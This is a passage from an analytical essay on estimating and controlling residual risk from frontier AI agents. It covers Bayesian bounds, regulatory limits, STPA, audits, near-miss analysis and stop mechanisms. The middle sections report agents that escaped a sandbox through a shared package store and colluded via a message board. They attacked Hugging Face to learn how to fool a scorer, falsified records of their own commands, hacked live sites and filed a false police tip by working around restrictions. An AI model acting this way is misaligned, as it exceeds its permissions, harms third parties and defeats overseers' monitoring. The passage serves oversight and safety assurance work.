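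METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration shows a milder version of the same problem. Brinsa notes that its confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate itself could range from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty varies. METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so a reader who looked only at the interval would have ruled out 1.1 too quickly.

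One objection to Ord and colleagues is that someone has to invent the one-in-a-thousand figure for a flawed argument. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues avoid this with the conservative Bayesian methods they developed in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The examiner states only how confident they are in the main claim, and for everything else assumes the worst case that the evidence allows.

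Before any tests, the worst case is dreadful. If Larkfield's examiner is 99% sure that the escape rate is at most one in a million, the remaining 1% could mean an environment that never works, so the chance of an escape could be as high as 1%. But an environment that bad would fail its first trial. After 1,000 clean trials, the most worrying possibility is an environment that fails about once in 1,000 attempts, which is bad enough to matter but has a 37% chance of passing every trial. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is then at most about:

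0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.37 ≈ 0.000005

Together, the safety case and 1,000 trials support a failure rate of five in a million, whereas the trials alone would support only a rate below 3,000 in a million. A good argument and a modest number of tests can therefore support a lower failure rate together than either could alone. This is a strong reply to the view that small risks are impossible to assess, and a reason for Larkfield to pay for both.

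The result still depends on the examiner being 99% sure of the safety case. At 90%, the bound would rise to about 40 in a million. Nobody has a long record of AI safety cases that later proved right or wrong, so an examiner would find it hard to defend either percentage. The trials must also resemble real escape attempts, and an agent released in March may try things that December's agents couldn't.

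Someone must also be able to notice failures for a clean record to count as evidence of safety. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's confidence in its monitoring on these grounds. In one of the company's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records, and until then it could have counted those runs as successes.

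### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

An examiner can estimate Larkfield's residual risk, but has no special authority to decide whether the public should bear it. In older hazardous industries, regulators usually set the limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that a worker should face at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from the job each year, and a member of the public at most 1 in 10,000 from somebody else's activity. It regards an annual chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

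The same regulator treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if it is higher than 1 in 5,000 a year. California's SB 53 uses almost the same number of deaths but sets no limit on likelihood.

At Anthropic, the people who decide work for the company or oversee it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes points at which senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto major advances in capability. He adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time. The trust could have asked for an external review of the August risk report but did not. These people may well decide carefully, but they have a commercial interest in the answer, and most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no say.

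*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that developers set explicit limits on risk and use them to help choose their capability thresholds. For now, it recommends basing release decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. This concern is reasonable, since well-informed forecasters can disagree 200-fold about the chance of an outbreak. But a regulator could allow for this uncertainty by specifying how cautious the estimate must be. For instance, it could require a developer to show that the 95th percentile of its estimate is within the limit, which would give a developer with poor evidence a reason to collect more.

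If 10 harmful attempts succeed each year, Larkfield stays within the British limit of 1 in 5,000 only if each success has less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of leading to 50 deaths. If 28 succeed because the controls fail together, that chance has to be below 1 in 140,000. Larkfield's examiner can help settle whether 10 or 28 attempts would succeed, but needs specialists in weapons and public health to estimate the chance that a success leads to 50 deaths.

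A limit for each company would not be enough either. If ten developers each used its whole allowance, the public would face about a 1 in 500 chance of such a disaster every year. Somebody outside the companies would have to set a limit for the industry and divide it among the developers.

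## Failure modes that nobody listed in advance

An estimate of Larkfield's residual risk covers only the routes to harm that somebody thought to put in the safety case. In 2026, agents at several developers caused harm by routes that their developers had not prepared for. These incidents are a useful test of foresight, but hindsight can easily distort the judgment. Once a failure is known, almost any long list of risks seems to contain it, and the control that would have stopped it looks obvious. A fairer test is whether a list had led anyone to put a working control against the failure in place before it happened.

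### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on several models, including a research model that it never intended to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

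The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or one another. But they could fetch software packages from a shared internal store, which had its own connection to the internet. Agents left messages for one another in the store and found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, where agents ran code on dozens of servers and copied private data.

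Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but some had read the test's published paper and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this long before they understood it. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

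| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left the first note for other agents | None |
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | The leaders of incident response did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
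| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents crashed the store, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff repaired the known flaws, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None, as OpenAI did not know |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to an investigation | Staff stopped the test and connected it to the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July |

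OpenAI took 69 days from the first note, and 23 days from the June alert, to recognise what was happening. Foresight would have helped in May, but by 27 June the responders already knew about the message board and misinterpreted it. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### What the outside investigators could see

Two METR employees and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) reports that the team discovered only on its second-to-last day how hard the agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the cases the team found were small and obvious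 experiments, but the team might have missed more skilful falsification.

The investigators had to work within several limits:

- OpenAI restricted them to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
- They could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.
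- OpenAI supplied the data. The investigators could ask for more but could not search its systems themselves.
- Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the team missed for some time, and they often described the attackers too charitably.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

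The most important limit for assurance is that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. Outsiders established in some detail what the agents did, but the public explanation of why the controls failed comes from OpenAI, with help from advisers it had hired.

### Misconfigured tests and a false police tip

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. It first found three attacks by Claude models on real organisations, the earliest from April. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the first scan missed a batch of transcripts and that a fourth case, from January, came to light later. In all four cases, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

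Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret signs that the systems were real, where a cautious model might have stopped. Claude was also sometimes willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a single outside partner had built all four tests. In August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems and altered them during a test by the security firm Irregular. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*, Irregular had made the configuration error, alerted Meta, and described the problem as the same one Anthropic had disclosed. Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system* recounts OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had attacked a live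 website in another of Irregular's tests. One supplier's test environments were therefore involved in incidents at three developers. An examiner who checked only the controls Larkfield runs itself would miss this kind of weakness.

The incidents Anthropic reported in October happened during more ordinary work. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip claiming to remember someone who matched a description. The site marked the tip as spam. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its October disclosure to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

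Claude's instructions for the task prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things, and submitting anything that could have destructive consequences, but they did not expressly rule out submitting forms. Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* gives these details and says Anthropic discovered the false murder tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. A longer list of prohibitions would have caught this case, but an agent can do many other things on a random web page.

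### Whether anyone had named these failures

| Incident | Earlier warning | Earlier ranking | Control meant to stop it | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Agents that cheat on tests or undermine safeguards | Below the risks for which OpenAI set thresholds | Sandboxes, a restricted package store and security monitoring | 11 days from internet access on 8 July to the alert on 19 July |
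| Claude's attacks during cyber tests | Agents that take risky actions without permission | Part of a risk rated "very low but not negligible" | Network isolation in a partner's test environment | About 3 months for the earliest April case, and at least 6 for the January one |
| False police tip | Models that work around restrictions | Under 0.01% of outputs, for another Claude model | Written instructions | 72 days |
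| Meta's break-in | Misconfigured networks, a familiar IT risk | Usually a routine fault | Network isolation in Irregular's test environment | Not disclosed in August |

People had listed the broad categories in advance. OpenAI's 2025 framework named "undermining safeguards" as a research subject but gave it no capability threshold of the kind it set for biology or cybersecurity. In early 2026 Anthropic identified eight routes to catastrophic sabotage, including persistent rogue deployments inside a developer, according to SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing*. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the overall rating for Claude Opus 4.6, the model assessed, and reports that it had occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks. In its May report on four companies,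 METR judged small rogue deployments plausible.

Some of these rankings may have been reasonable. The July attack was not a catastrophe, so it doesn't prove that a "very low" rating for catastrophe was wrong. The rating for restriction-breaking is more misleading, because a low rate can still produce many events. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate below 0.01% of completions. At 0.01%, a developer whose agents produce 10 million completions would have 1,000 such events.

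The details were much harder to predict. Cotra studies AI risk professionally and had read OpenAI's first announcement, but still expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and wanted the answer keys. A comment from LessWrong's curators under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* makes the same distinction. People had long predicted that agents would deceptively pursue arbitrary goals, but the commenter had not predicted that recruiters would persuade other agents to sacrifice their own tasks.

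An entry such as "rogue deployment" is too general to lead an examiner to inspect a package store. It also has no effect if the controls don't cover the place where the failure happens. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but they weren't running in the research environment. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release. Larkfield's examiner could act on that warning by checking which controls cover internal tests, without predicting any particular attack.

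### Why new failures resist ranking

To score how likely a failure is, an examiner needs some record of how often it happens. A failure that has never occurred has no such record, and tests in which it doesn't appear only set an upper limit on its rate. If the next model is better at hacking, that limit may not apply.

New capabilities also turn harmless parts of a system into routes to harm. OpenAI's package store had unreported flaws that mattered much more once agents could find and use them. Larkfield would have had no obvious reason to rank such a store as a high risk, since the store was meant to reduce direct contact with the internet.

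Interaction between agents adds further failure modes. Among 1,200 agents there are 719,400 possible pairs, before counting larger groups. Wijk and colleagues found that agents on the message board reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some gave up their own tasks to run experiments for the rest. An examiner who tested one agent at a time would have seen none of this. The examiner also cannot list everything on the internet that an escaped agent might find useful.

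### Analysing control instead of broken parts

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, helps to find accidents that can happen without any component breaking. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, the actions each can take and the feedback each receives. For every action, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe, and finally they look for the causes. At Larkfield, the on-call engineer controls the agent tests and can stop them:

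| How the action could be unsafe | Example at Larkfield |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it when needed | The engineer sees an alert but thinks the agent is harmless |
| The controller takes it when it causes harm | Stopping the test also deletes the only records of what the agent did |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engineer cancels a password after the agent has used it to create another |
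| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The test resumes before anyone understands the cause |

OpenAI's July timeline fits the first and last rows well. An analyst could have written both rows before the incident without imagining a message board. When looking for causes, the analyst would then have asked how the engineer learns what other teams have seen. At OpenAI, the observation from late May did not reach the people who needed it.

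In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that might work against its developer. Mylius derived a list of unsafe control actions, traced how some of them could lead to losses, and found causes that a less structured analysis might miss. The system was hypothetical, and the demonstration doesn't show how many real failures the method would find or how many false leads an examiner would have to follow.

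STPA also depends on how complete its diagram of the system is. OpenAI didn't know that the agents' message board connected them, so a diagram that accurately copied OpenAI's design would have left out that connection. Larkfield's analysts could partly compensate by treating every shared service as a possible channel between agents, whatever its purpose.

### Searching a model without knowing what is wrong

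In a blind audit, people search for a fault without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high ratings from the automated scorers used in AI training, even where this made its answers worse for users. They taught it 52 invented biases of these scorers, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate. The model also learned to exploit biases it had not directly practised exploiting, and to avoid revealing its objective.

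Four teams then had up to three days to work out what was wrong. Three had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed. Access seems to matter a great deal when the examiner has no list to work from, though four teams and one model are a small sample. The test also offered two advantages that Larkfield's examiner would lack. The teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents about the invented biases.

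Anthropic later automated such searches. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI investigator identified the planted objective in about 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the results of many attempts, the success rate rose to 42%. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have about a 75% chance of including at least one correct answer. But an auditor who doesn't know the answer has to pick it out from the wrong ones, so the chance of choosing correctly is lower.

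These experiments give an examiner a rare measurement of how often a search finds a fault that the searcher couldn't name beforehand. The 42% applies only to faults like the planted one, so if Larkfield paid for an automated audit that found nothing, the examiner should report how often the same method finds planted faults of several kinds.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A model may behave well in 1,000 tests and badly once in a million real conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks. The method estimates the probability that each test request will produce a bad answer, rather than just recording whether it did. This probability can be tiny but still measurable. The method then tracks how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

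Suppose the riskiest of Larkfield's first 100 test requests has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁵ chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 5, or by a sixth. The method assumes that it falls by the same fraction with each tenfold increase in requests. The exponent would be about 4.2 after 10,000 requests, 3.5 after 100,000 and 2.9 after a million. The riskiest of a million requests would have about a 1 in 800 chance of producing dangerous instructions, far higher than any request in the test.

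Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. For the riskiest request, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the measured value, which is accurate enough to show Larkfield that 1,000 clean tests are misleading. But the examiner must still specify the behaviour to measure. The method helps with a specified failure that is too rare to appear in testing, and wouldn't have led the examiner to look for a message board. It also assumes that users will send the same mix of requests as the testers.

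### Learning from near misses

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and shut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. In March 1979 a similar sequence at Three Mile Island melted about half of a reactor's core. Engineers wrote warnings after the first event, but the warnings did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in time.

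The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to learn from such events. Analysts enter a real plant event, such as a failed pump, into a model of how accidents develop. They treat the failures that occurred as certain, keep the normal failure rates for everything else, and calculate how likely the event was to end in core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that chance was at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000.

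Larkfield could do the same if a test agent reached the internet and an engineer quickly cut it off. Suppose the alarm misses 10% of such escapes, staff respond too late to 20% of the alarms that sound, and an agent left alone has a 5% chance of doing serious harm. The chance that this escape would have ended in serious harm was:

(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) × 0.05 = 0.014

Three such escapes a year would imply about a 4% annual chance of serious harm, even if no escape had ever caused any. Larkfield would also have a reason to investigate each escape as though it had caused serious harm. The accident model is the weak point, because nobody has good figures for what an agent does after it escapes. Rough probability bands would still distinguish an escape with a 1% chance of causing serious harm from one with a one-in-a-million chance.

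By this standard, what OpenAI's responders saw on 27 June was probably a serious precursor. Such events have to be reported to somebody who will analyse them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Legal duties to report serious harm don't cover near misses that cause no harm.

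Public records can't replace internal ones. The OECD's monitor has a category for "hazards", in which harm is credible but has not yet happened. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), one of its entries, shows that the monitor classifies events from news articles, so it can only include events that have reached the press. American aviation has a better model. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them, and reporting can protect them from some penalties. An AI version would let Larkfield's engineers report a strange test run without proving it was dangerous.

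### Estimating how often something new will appear

A good register of incidents also allows a rough estimate of how much it is missing. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

Chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ total incidents

If a register holds 400 incidents and 30 of them are the only examples of their type, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is 30 ÷ 400, or 7.5%. The reasoning is to treat each incident in turn as if it had arrived last. It would have been of a new type only if no other incident in the register shared its type, which is true of 30 of the 400.

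At a 7.5% chance per incident, the chance of at least one surprise in the next 20 incidents is nearly 80%. The 7.5% estimate is uncertain. If 15 other types had appeared exactly twice, its standard error would be about two percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 4% to 11%.

The estimate depends on how the examiner defines a type of incident. The cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all one type if the category is "agent breaks into another company", but the Hugging Face attack is the only one of its type if the category is "agent attacks a company to learn how a test is scored". If the categories are narrow enough, every incident is its own type and the estimate rises to 100%. The examiner should therefore fix the categories before counting and make them broad enough that two incidents of one type call for similar controls.

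The formula also works only if the next incident comes from the same mixture as the last 400. Suppose Larkfield introduces a new kind of agent that causes half of all future incidents, and 60% of the agent's incidents are of new types. The true chance that the next incident is of a new type is then about 34%, but the estimate from the register is still 7.5%. The register also leaves out undetected incidents, and incidents with a shared cause, like those in Irregular's test environments, carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

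Even if the 7.5% estimate is correct, it does not measure severity. The new type of fault might be a chatbot insulting customers or an agent shutting down a hospital. The estimate is most useful for deciding when to stop searching. If testers find 200 faults in the current version of Larkfield's agent and only two are the sole examples of their type, more testing of the same sort will mostly find types they have already seen. If 80 are, it will still find many new types.

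### Controls that work on failures without a name

Some controls don't depend on anyone predicting the failure. An agent with no route to the internet can't attack Hugging Face, whatever its reason. After the incident, OpenAI initially denied its research workloads all outbound network access, and it later removed the package store from that environment. Limits on access are probably the strongest control of this kind, but they make agents less useful, since agents need software and data to do their work.

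To give assurance about such limits, Larkfield's examiner would have to inspect the running machines and list every connection and shared password, because a diagram shows only the intended ones. The examiner should treat each permitted service as a possible exit and have skilled people and strong agents try to get through it, including groups of agents working together. Suppliers' test environments need the same examination. The examiner should check again after any change to the network.

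Releasing a model in stages limits the damage from a failure nobody predicted. Suppose a fault in Larkfield's new model causes harm once in 100,000 requests, and customers send a million requests a day. A full release would cause about 100 harmful events in ten days. A release to 1% of customers would cause about one in the same period, and Larkfield would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one case to learn from. The examiner needs evidence that the early customers resemble the later ones, that someone looks for unexpected harm, and that a bad result has delayed a release. The stages also have to begin inside the company, because the research model behind the July attack never went on sale.

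Anomaly detection looks for departures from normal behaviour, such as an agent sending thousands of requests to a package store. It can catch a failure that nobody has described, but it produces many false alarms. Suppose 10 of Larkfield's 100,000 daily agent runs are dangerous, and a detector flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Staff will receive about 109 alerts a day, of which nine are real. After a month of mostly false alarms, a tired engineer could easily dismiss a real one.

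A detector can also learn to treat a problem as normal if its training data already contains that problem. OpenAI's agents were already exchanging messages in May, so a system trained on June's records might have treated the message board as routine. Agents that falsify their own records are a further problem, and METR argued in October that developers should protect monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. An examiner could test for these failures with unannounced drills designed by people who have not seen the detection rules. The results should include how many drills staff noticed and how long they took to make the right decision.

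Anthropic has since built a control that targets an outcome regardless of the method used to reach it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model that aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. It would apply to many kinds of escape that nobody has thought of, but it might miss an agent that did harm entirely within its permissions.

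These controls are all more useful if the company can stop its agents quickly. OpenAI had trouble stopping all of them. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still in use. Exercises in 2025 had already suggested that stopping agents would be difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that in the institute's simulations of a loss of control at an AI developer, monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

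Assurance that a developer can stop its models requires a complete inventory of running models and a timed drill on the live system. The stop mechanism must not depend on machines that an agent could take over, because by 19 July OpenAI's agents had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Someone with the authority to use the mechanism must be on duty at all hours.

The on-call staff at OpenAI could have recommended a stop on 27 June, but judged it unnecessary. Larkfield could change the default so that a test pauses automatically if nobody can explain an agent's behaviour within an hour. Most pauses would prove unnecessary and waste some computing time. An examiner could check compliance from the records of alerts and pauses, without knowing what the agents had been trying to do.
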